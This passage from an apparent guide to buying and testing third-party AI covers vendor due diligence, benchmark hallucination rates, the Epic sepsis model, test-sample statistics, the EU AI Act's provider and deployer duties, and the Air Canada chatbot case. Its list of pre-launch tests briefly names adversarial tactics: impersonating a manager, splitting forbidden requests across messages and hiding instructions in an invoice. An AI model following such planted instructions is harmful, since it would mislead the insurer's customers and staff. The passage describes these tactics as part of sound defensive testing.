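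Some companies may have decided that they don't need deep knowledge of a tool that drafts emails, which is reasonable, but the same decision is worse for a system that affects customers' claims.

The survey also found that the three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. An insurer that buys from five vendors to avoid depending on one may therefore find that several of them use the same cloud company. It can check this by comparing the vendors' lists of subcontractors.

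### How many companies check vendors' AI

Outside UK finance, surveys suggest that most companies don't yet ask vendors much about AI. *AI gains ground in third-party due diligence as vendor AI oversight trails* (Jaeger, 2026) reports a Compliance Week survey in which only 38% of organisations tracked how their third parties use or govern AI, although more than half used AI in their own due diligence.

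Survey data from Ethisphere, a company that advises on business ethics, show that 35% of organisations include AI risk in their ethics and compliance checks on third parties. Only 15% put safeguards on AI into the codes of conduct they give to third parties, according to Ethisphere's *Ethics & Compliance Teams Are Exposed on AI Third-Party Governance* (2025).

These figures may be somewhat low, because compliance staff do not see every check. In ProcessUnity's survey, the security team was most often responsible for assessing third parties (30%), followed by the IT department (22%). A compliance officer could truthfully say that the compliance team doesn't track vendors' AI even if the security team sends every vendor the AI-CAIQ. But a company can also say it tracks AI after adding a single question to a form, such as "Do you use AI?" The insurer would learn almost nothing by asking that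 of a vendor that sells an AI assistant.

### Staff, delays and vendors that never reply

Companies that want to do more are short of time. More than half of the companies in GAN Integrity's *The State of Third-Party Due Diligence* managed over 500 third parties, while 52% ran their whole compliance programme with the equivalent of ten or fewer full-time staff. GAN Integrity carried out the survey with Compliance Week in March and April 2025. It covered 181 professionals, mostly in compliance and risk, according to Compliance Week's *CW survey finds compliance teams struggling to scale due diligence*.

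Published figures on how long the checks take differ widely. In GAN Integrity's survey, 71% finished initial due diligence within two weeks, while the more thorough checks on riskier third parties took longer than four weeks in 24% of cases. In ProcessUnity's survey, 64% of organisations with more than 10,000 employees and 55% of smaller ones said an assessment takes more than four months.

Much of the difference probably comes from what people count as a check. An initial check might involve looking up a company's registration, finances and legal history, which staff can do without the vendor's help. ProcessUnity measured the time from launch to closure, which can include waiting for a questionnaire and for the vendor to fix problems. The insurer's check on its claims assistant is closer to what ProcessUnity measured.

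ProcessUnity's survey may overstate the work involved in assessing vendors. It found that 63% of organisations need more than 40 hours of staff time for one assessment, and that 61% assess more than 660 third parties a year. At least 24% must therefore be in both groups, and each of these would need over 26,400 hours a year, or about 15 full-time staff. Some large companies have teams of that size, but others may have given the hours for their hardest cases or guessed. ProcessUnity also sells software meant to reduce this work, so it benefits if the burden looks heavy.

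The survey's findings on delay are still useful. Of the organisations surveyed, 40% had a backlog of assessments. The main causes were limited resources, vendors that didn't respond and vendors that sent incomplete information, each named by more than 60% of those asked. On average, 27% of vendors never responded to an assessment.

If a vendor that wants the insurer's business doesn't answer its questions, the insurer can buy from someone else. Very large suppliers are harder to deal with because they may decline to fill in forms for small customers. The insurer would then have to work from the supplier's published reports and terms, and record which questions they don't answer. If too many questions are unanswered for a high-tier use, a smaller vendor that answers them may be the better choice.

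Long checks also increase the pressure to launch before the vendor has fixed the problems found. In ProcessUnity's survey, 16% of organisations completed at least 90% of the fixes before taking on a vendor, and 18% completed none. Among organisations that completed half or less, 66% blamed a lack of resources and 46% said the business needed the vendor immediately.

Approval with conditions can therefore easily become unconditional in practice. Suppose the insurer signs in March and gives the vendor until June to fix the problem with the company that keeps messages for a year. If the assistant starts answering customers in April, that company will receive 50,000 messages a month in the meantime, and the insurer will have little leverage left. The insurer would do better to allow the launch only after someone has checked the fix, because the vendor would then have a reason to hurry.

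### Whether the questionnaires are worth the trouble

Critics say that questionnaires produce little but paperwork, because a vendor's sales staff can copy the answers from the last form and the buyer's staff can file them unread. ProcessUnity's survey gives this criticism some support, since 51% of respondents said their organisation doesn't measure whether its assessments work. Among large organisations, 66% considered their assessments effective at reducing the risk of a breach, compared with 40% of smaller ones. Yet 89% of large organisations and 92% of smaller ones had suffered at least one breach or security incident through a third party in the past year.

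The breach figures are weaker evidence than they look, because large organisations usually have more suppliers and so more chances of suffering at least one incident. Their figure might be even higher without good checks. The survey is also about security incidents, so it cannot show whether a questionnaire helps a buyer avoid an assistant that wrongly refuses claims.

Mitratech's *Third‑Party AI*, from a company that sells risk management software, reports that few organisations have ever ended a contract with a vendor over concerns about AI. The checks may still have consequences that this count misses. It would exclude the vendors that the insurer rejected during screening, before signing a contract, and any vendor that improved its product after an awkward question.

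A better argument for the process is that it creates a record. If the vendor writes that nobody trains a model on customers' messages, and the insurer later finds that somebody has, the insurer can show what it was told. How useful this is depends on whether the contract makes the answers binding. But the record can also hurt the insurer. If a customer's medical details leaked from the logging company, a file showing that staff knew about that company and launched anyway would be awkward to explain to the customer.

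On present evidence, a questionnaire seems worth sending for a high-tier use if someone reads the answers, asks for proof and can reject the vendor. Otherwise, the critics are largely right. A buyer can also shorten the questionnaire by dropping any question whose answer wouldn't change its decision. The insurer would probably buy the assistant whether or not the vendor reviews its audit policies every year, so it can skip that question and use the time to test the assistant on another doctored invoice.

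## Testing a bought model before launch

When the insurer chooses a vendor for its claims assistant, it has the vendor's answers to its questions and the model provider's system card. It still doesn't know how often the assistant will wrongly tell customers they aren't covered. The provider's general tests can't show this because they didn't include the insurer's policies, the vendor's instructions, or customers who send unfinished sentences and photos of water damage. In those tests, wrongly telling a customer they aren't covered also tends to be scored as no worse than giving the wrong opening hours.

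### What a general benchmark can tell the insurer

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a set of factual questions on subjects such as business, law and health. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, uses it to measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The firm calls this the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

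The rate differs greatly among leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% at high effort, while in September 2026 Artificial Analysis reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. The September figure comes from an earlier version of the test, but Artificial Analysis has since removed only questions that had become too easy, which should hardly affect the rate. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and Artificial Analysis tests some models at several settings. If the vendor chooses the setting, the insurer should find out which one its customers will get and test the assistant with it.

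A model with a high hallucination rate can still give few wrong answers, because the formula leaves out the questions it gets right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. The overall score is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to answer correctly. A hypothetical model that got only 60% right but had a hallucination rate of 4% would answer fewer than 2% of the questions wrongly. The insurer might prefer the model with fewer right answers, since staff can take over when the assistant declines to answer.

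Results also go out of date quickly. GPT-6 Astra's 51% was down from its predecessor's 92%. The best model depends on the subject too. In Artificial Analysis's April results, models from three companies led in the six subject areas, and the firm suggested choosing a model for the particular use.

The benchmark mainly tests a model's recall, while the claims assistant is supposed to look up the customer's policy. A low rate on the benchmark is therefore a good reason to try a model, but it is weak evidence of how often the assistant will misread an exclusion for flood damage.

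### The sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

Hospitals have found that a vendor's results can differ widely from their own. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals began using the model.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so a coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's records and found an AUROC of 0.63.

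The records covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them involving sepsis. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, and raised alerts for 18% of all stays. It therefore found 843 cases with alerts on roughly 6,900 stays, so about seven in eight alerts were false alarms.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to help.

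The insurer could run into the same problem with definitions. Suppose the vendor counts an answer as correct unless the customer complains. A customer who believes a wrong refusal has no reason to complain, so the vendor would count the most harmful errors as correct answers.

Results at one hospital also did not reliably predict results at another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies of the sepsis model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Across nine hospitals in a single network, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

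A vendor's figures can be accurate for one model and too high for another. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's model for predicting when a patient will deteriorate scored 0.79 in outside studies and 0.80 in Epic's own tests, but its end-of-life model scored only 0.76 in outside studies, compared with 0.89 in Epic's tests. A hospital that looked only at Epic's figures could not have known which one was accurate.

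Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in November 2022. It is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old one at every site.

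Even so, each health system would have had to choose its own alert level. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one needed to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At those levels, only 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. A hospital that copied another's setting could have missed many more patients or sent its nurses far too many alerts.

The new version may also look somewhat better than it is, because the hospitals were already using its alerts during the study. An alert may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The study didn't measure whether fewer patients died. Epic told the researchers that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results.

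### Six tests that need no access to the model's insides

The Michigan researchers could test Epic's model without seeing how it worked, because they had its scores and knew what had happened to the patients. The insurer can do something similar with a test copy of the assistant. A sensible order starts with the tests that put no customers at risk:

1. Past cases. The insurer takes a random sample of last year's messages, removes the names, and has two claims handlers write down the correct answers before they see the assistant's. If they disagree, the policy wording may be unclear, which is worth knowing in itself. The vendor shouldn't see the questions beforehand, because it could adjust the product to fit them.
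2. Customer groups. Staff compare the answers that different groups get, such as fluent writers and people writing in a second language.
3. Adversarial prompts. Security staff try to make the assistant misbehave, for example by claiming to be a manager, spreading a forbidden request over several messages or hiding instructions in an invoice.
4. Data leaks. The insurer sets up two invented customers and gives each a distinctive detail, such as a very rare illness. A tester logs in as one customer, asks about the other in as many ways as possible, and searches every reply for the detail.
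5. A trial alongside staff. Employees answer customers as usual while the assistant writes its own replies, which nobody sends. A reviewer then compares them.
6. A limited release. The assistant answers a small, randomly chosen share of customers, and staff check its work closely.

To compare the groups, the insurer could count the errors in each, but it would need about 2,300 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%.

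The insurer would need fewer answers if it tested questions in pairs. Suppose people who speak English as a second language rewrite 200 fluently written questions in their own words, and the assistant answers both versions. In 12 pairs it gets only the original right, and in two pairs it gets only the rewritten version right. If fluency made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so these 400 answers would give the insurer good evidence of unfair treatment.

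A low average success rate gives little protection against attackers, because they can choose their method and repeat it. If a trick works once in 100 tries, someone who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The insurer should therefore treat any leak of another customer's data as a reason to delay the launch until the vendor has fixed the cause.

In the trial alongside staff, employees shouldn't see the assistant's reply before writing their own, or they may copy its mistakes. The trial also measures how often employees are wrong. If they wrongly refuse 40 customers a month, an assistant that wrongly refuses 25 would be an improvement, although the insurer would still want to catch those 25. Hospitals used a similar method for the sepsis model. After the second version started producing the alerts, they kept calculating the first version's scores in the background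 so the researchers could compare both on the same patients.

A limited release is the only one of these tests that shows how customers react to the assistant. Some may stop asking after a vague answer, or send kinds of messages that no one sent to a human. If the assistant handles 5% of the insurer's traffic, it answers 2,500 messages a month. At the rate the insurer expects, one or two of those answers would probably be wrong refusals. Staff would have to check a sample of the other answers too, because confidently promising a customer cover that doesn't exist can also be expensive.

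### What 300 clean test cases prove

Suppose the insurer defines a serious error as wrongly telling a customer that the policy doesn't cover a loss, and finds none in a test of 300 past cases. Such errors are rare, so 300 cases may be too few to reveal one.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through n random cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

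(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

At an error rate of 1%, the assistant would make about 500 serious errors in 50,000 messages a month, 20 times the insurer's estimate of 25. An assistant with an error rate above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test, but the test doesn't suggest that this assistant's rate is as high as 1%. An assistant with a rate of 0.2%, or 100 serious errors a month, would get through 300 cases without a serious error more than half the time.

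A handy approximation for the upper bound is 3 divided by the number of clean cases. The exact formula gives these figures:

| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Monthly errors this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 5,990 | 0.05% | 25 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 5 |

So the insurer needs about 3,000 clean cases to support a bound of 0.1%. If a claims handler takes five minutes to work out and check each answer, 300 cases take 25 hours and 3,000 take 250 hours. The insurer had planned 40 hours for the whole review.

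If the assistant makes 25 serious errors a month, as the insurer expects, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without one. After a single error, the insurer would need about 4,700 cases in total to support the same bound. The insurer should therefore set the number of cases and the pass mark beforehand. Otherwise, staff may be tempted to keep adding cases until the result looks good.

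The insurer can save a lot of work by testing the messages where wrong refusals are most likely. Suppose only 4% of messages, or 2,000 a month, involve a policy exclusion, and wrong refusals occur only among these. If 300 random cases of this kind produce no serious error, the upper bound on the error rate is still about 1%, but that is now only 20 errors a month, a bound 25 times lower for the same 25 hours of work. This bound doesn't hold if wrong refusals also occur in other messages, so the insurer should test some of those too.

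All these figures assume that the test cases resemble live ones. There are several ways for this to go wrong:

- The sample comes from a dry summer, and the assistant launches just before the winter floods.
- Staff choose clear, well-written questions because they are easier to mark.
- The insurer asks the same 300 questions ten times each and counts them as 3,000 cases. Repetition shows whether the answers vary, but it doesn't add new kinds of question.
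- The vendor changes the model or its instructions after the test.

The calculation also assumes that the people marking the answers notice every serious error. If they miss one in five, then finding no serious errors in 2,995 cases gives an upper bound on the serious error rate of about 0.125%, instead of 0.1%. The insurer could use another AI model to mark the answers more cheaply, but it would first have to measure how many errors that model misses.

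An overall bound can also hide a problem in a small group. If 30 of the 300 cases come from people writing in a second language and the model passes all 30, the upper bound on the failure rate for that group is still about 10%.

### How many hospitals test on their own patients

Hospitals are the best-documented buyers of AI in the US because the American Hospital Association regularly surveys them about it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those had models from the company that supplied their health record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

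Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had built them themselves, had higher profit margins, or belonged to a larger health system. Yet a hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere has more reason to check whether it works locally. Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients.

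More recent federal figures show some progress. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, separate hospitals that tested most of their models from those that tested only some:

| Hospitals using predictive AI that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
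| At least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| At least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |

The improvement came mostly from hospitals testing more of their models, while the share doing any testing hardly changed. The figures from Nong and colleagues are close to the 2023 figures for "all or most models", so comparing their 61% with the 82% for 2024 would be misleading.

In 2024, 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias. Only about 3% said they had tested none of their models for accuracy, and about 5% said they had tested none for bias. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether a test took place, any test probably had little influence on the decision to use the model.

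*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports how many hospitals checked their models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch. Among hospitals using predictive models in 2024, 47% did all three for most or all of their models. Another 33% did none of the three that widely, though some may have checked a few models.

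These are probably the best national figures for any industry, but they are self-reported, and only about half of the invited hospitals took part. The survey also doesn't measure the quality of the tests. A hospital that compared a model's scores with the records of 50 patients could give the same answer as one that used 50,000.

There is less information about generative AI, which hospitals have adopted quickly. The share using it within their health record systems rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, and the 2025 share was 77% when tools outside those systems are included (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The most common use was software that writes a medical note from a recording of the consultation. The paper gives detailed figures on uses and suppliers, but none on testing.

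In the 2024 survey, 28% of the hospitals that carried out none of the three checks on most of their predictive models were already using generative AI. They may have tested the generative tools more carefully than the predictive models, but it would be optimistic to assume so.

### What stops companies from testing

Hospitals have an advantage when they test a model that predicts sepsis, because they can usually find out later whether a patient had it. The insurer's archive contains the answers that staff gave to customers, but nobody recorded whether those answers were correct, so someone has to check every test case against the policy. Notes and letters are even harder to mark, because two good summaries of the same consultation can use different words, and a fluent summary can leave out an allergy.

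The people who can judge the answers have other work to do. An experienced claims handler who spends 250 hours on test cases isn't settling claims during that time. A software tester would be easier to spare but may not notice that the assistant has misread an exclusion. Deng and colleagues found that AI teams in industry had begun to involve users and subject experts in their work, but that this often caused friction. Many of those teams work at companies that build AI and employ specialists for it, whereas a retailer or a small insurer may have nobody who has designed such a test.

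Surveys outside healthcare tend to cover policies and committees, so it is hard to say how many companies test generative systems properly. Reuel and colleagues did ask executives in early 2024 about particular safeguards, including red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They gave credit for a safeguard only if it was fully in operation, so a company that had red-teamed its main chatbot but none of its smaller ones could get the same score as a company that had done no red teaming.

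The vendor's terms may also forbid attacks on the product, limit the number of test messages or prevent the customer from sharing the results. Vendors have some good reasons for these restrictions, since an attack on a shared system could affect other clients. The insurer has already rejected the vendors that refused to allow any testing, but it still needs written permission for the attacks and a separate copy of the assistant to try them on. It should check the message limit before planning the test, because a trial account limited to 500 messages can't support a bound of 0.1%.

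## How the law divides duties between provider and deployer

The insurer has its own reasons to test the claims assistant, because wrong refusals harm customers and could lead to lawsuits. In some places the law also requires companies to assess or monitor the AI they use, and it divides this work between the company that supplies a system (the provider) and the company that uses it (the deployer). The EU's AI Act sets out this division in the most detail. It entered into force in August 2024, but its main duties for deployers don't start until December 2027.

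### Who is who under the EU's AI Act

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. For the claims assistant, the vendor is the provider of the system, the company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose model, and the insurer is the deployer. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if the system's output is used there, so it can apply to an American insurer with customers in Spain.

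Most of the duties depend on whether a system is high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. Others qualify because their use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes screening job applications, judging whether people can repay a loan, and assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance.

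A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a tool that recommends a course level for each student as high-risk, but not one that suggests questions for the teacher to ask beforehand.

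The insurer's assistant answers questions about home and car policies, which are not on the Act's high-risk list. A company that assessed only systems on that list would therefore skip the assistant, although the insurer's own rule puts it in the high tier.

### What deployers of high-risk systems must do

Suppose the insurer also sells health insurance and buys a system that sets premiums from applicants' medical histories. That system would be high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text on deployers, the insurer would have to:

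- use the system according to the vendor's instructions;
- put people in charge of oversight who have the competence, training, authority and support for it;
- make sure the data it feeds in is relevant and representative enough, as far as it controls that data;
- monitor the system, and if normal use may endanger people's health, safety or rights, stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities;
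- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
- tell applicants that it uses AI to make decisions about them or to help make them.

Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. For banks and insurers, following the governance rules in EU financial law counts as meeting the basic monitoring duty.

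None of these duties requires the insurer to measure the error rate on its own cases before launch. The Act puts most of the testing on the vendor and requires the deployer to follow the instructions. This is a weakness because a hospital could have used Epic's sepsis model exactly as instructed and still missed most of its sepsis cases, as the University of Michigan's test suggests. The duty to keep logs is also weaker when the vendor runs the system, because the vendor then often controls the logs.

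Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A bank that scores loan applicants therefore needs an assessment, while a retailer that screens job applicants does not, although an unfair rejection can do as much damage in either case.

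Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended wording, under which the assessment describes how the company will use the system, for how long and how often; who could be harmed and how; how people will oversee the system; and what the company will do if the harm occurs, including how it handles complaints. The company sends the results to the authorities and updates the results when something changes. It may also rely on an assessment the provider has already made. This saves work, but the vendor of the premium system may know little about the insurer's customers or how they complain.

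### How a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on the provider's much heavier duties without meaning to. Under Article 25 this happens if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The contract can leave the duties with the original provider.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

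The third can happen without anyone noticing. Suppose a manager at the insurer sets the meeting-notes tool to rate how much each employee contributes, and uses the ratings in performance reviews. Monitoring and evaluating workers is on the Annex III list, so the insurer would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need a quality management system, technical documentation and a formal assessment that the tool meets the Act's requirements, and would have to register the tool in an EU database. That is too much work for a meeting-notes tool, so the sensible response is to turn the ratings off. The insurer can do that only if somebody notices the new use, which is another reason for the owner of each system to report changes in how people use it.

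The vendor stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made failure to help punishable by a fine. The help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The vendor does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Vendors can easily add such a clause to their terms, so the insurer should check for it before changing anything.

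A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. It is unclear whether connecting a new archive or switching to another model would qualify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the regulation think tank CERRE, noted in June that the EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines for this.

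The test is clearer for companies that retrain a general-purpose model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that its duties then cover only the modification. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* sets out the threshold: the retraining must use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company can't estimate that figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Few companies that buy AI will come close to either limit. For example, a vendor that fine-tunes an ordinary model with 10²⁰ calculations would reach about 0.3% of the lower one.

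### What the model provider owes

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that plan to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must enable those companies to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties. It must include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the formats it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers must also publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Most openly licensed models are exempt from the documentation duty.

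The model provider gives the documentation to the vendor, and the Act does not require the vendor to pass it on to the insurer. The minimum information the vendor must receive also does not include test results, although the model provider has to keep these for the AI Office. To see the documentation, the insurer has to ask the vendor, which may have promised the model provider to keep it confidential.

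### The claims assistant in three versions

The outcome depends more on the kind of insurance than on how much the insurer changes the assistant. The last column shows what the Act will require from December 2027 if the system prices health insurance.

| What the insurer does | Home and car claims | Health insurance pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the system as sold | Deployer with few duties | Deployer with the duties in Articles 26 and 27 |
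| Sells it under its own name | Provider of an ordinary system | Provider of a high-risk system, unless the contract leaves the duties with the vendor |
| Changes what it decides | Still not high-risk if it decides claims | Provider, if the insurer turned a claims assistant into the pricing system |

In the first version, the vendor must design the assistant so that customers know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. The insurer must help its staff understand AI and avoid uses the Act bans.

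In the second case, the insurer offers the assistant to smaller insurers under its own brand. Article 25's rule on rebranding covers only high-risk systems, but the general definition of a provider includes a company that has a system developed and markets it under its own name. A company that relabels a finished product could argue that it did not have the product developed. The insurer would be wise to assume that it is the provider and check that the assistant identifies itself as AI.

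The third version, which refuses flood claims by itself, can do more harm than an assistant that answers questions, but it is not on the Act's list. The list covers insurance only where AI assesses risk or sets prices for life and health cover, not where it refuses a home or car claim.

The insurer would still have to follow the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. The insurer might be able to justify such decisions as necessary for its contract with the customer, but the customer could then contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. The rule may still apply if an employee approves every refusal without reading it. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that Article 22 covered the automated scores produced by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, when lenders relied heavily on them.

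### What applies in December 2026

The July amendments postponed most of the rules that matter to deployers. The EU said this was mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned uses, such as inferring workers' emotions | Providers and deployers | February 2025, with new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
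| Support staff's understanding of AI | Providers and deployers | February 2025, in a softer form since July 2026 |
| Give documentation to companies that build on a general-purpose model | Model providers | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Tell people they are talking to AI | Providers of systems | August 2026 |
| Articles 25 to 27, for uses listed in Annex III | New providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
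| The same articles, for AI in regulated products | New providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

Even after those dates, many systems will be exempt. The high-risk rules will apply to a system that was already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. If a vendor sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, neither the vendor nor an employer that buys the unchanged tool in 2030 would have these duties.

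Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the design alone, even if a change would improve the product. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the trigger as a substantial modification, but the regulation refers to "significant changes in their designs". It is too early to know how authorities will treat a vendor that replaces the model behind its product every few months.

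### The United States

The US has no general federal law requiring companies to assess the AI they buy. Laws on discrimination, lending and consumer protection apply whether or not a company uses AI. Some states have added their own rules, which the federal government is trying to limit. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) mentions a federal task force set up to identify and challenge state AI laws.

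California law imposes the clearest duty to assess. The state's privacy agency requires larger businesses to carry out a risk assessment before activities such as processing sensitive personal data or using automated technology for significant decisions about people, including those on jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. For activities that began before 2026 and continue, the deadline is 31 December 2027. A business that supplies the technology must also give the buyer the facts it needs for its own assessment. This would help buyers whose vendors decline to answer questionnaires.

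Colorado, by contrast, has retreated from what many people called the first comprehensive AI law in the country. It passed the law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before the main duties had taken effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists impact assessments among the requirements that the state dropped. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and explaining bad outcomes to them. It applies only when a tool "materially influences" an important decision, and a company may be tempted to deny that its tool does.

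Colorado's new law also requires developers to disclose less than the 2024 act it replaced. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the 2024 act would have required them to give deployers summaries of the training data and known risks of discrimination. The new law focuses on intended uses, limitations and ways to reduce risk. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, provided the attorney general finishes the rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it.

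In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not its chatbot. The same regulators' 2023 guidance on third parties covers both, and under it a bank remains responsible for work it hands to another company.

State regulators supervise American insurers, and their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, published a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. Roughly half of the states have adopted it. Under the bulletin, regulators expect an insurer to have a written programme for its AI, including systems it buys, and to check vendors before relying on them. For an American insurer with a claims assistant, the bulletin is more relevant than the EU's list of high-risk uses.

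### Regulated firms in the UK

The UK has no general AI law either. Financial regulators apply their existing rules, which keep a firm responsible for tasks it outsources and make senior managers personally accountable for their areas. An insurer must handle claims promptly and fairly and must not reject them unreasonably. These duties apply whoever trained the model, so an insurer cannot defend a wrong refusal by blaming the vendor's assistant. The rules don't specify how many test cases an insurer needs. Most firms in the Bank of England's latest survey still relied mainly on vendors' assurances, which suggests that a general duty alone does not lead to much independent checking.

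### Two court cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the deployer responsible for its chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. He bought his tickets, applied, and learned that Air Canada did not give bereavement refunds after travel, a policy stated on another page of its website.

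Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024, saying that it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

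The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, so the case is perhaps more famous than it deserves to be. But its reasoning is ordinary and would easily apply to an insurer whose assistant wrongly tells a customer that her policy excludes flood damage. No vendor took part in the case. Air Canada's contract with any vendor would have determined whether it could recover its loss from that vendor.

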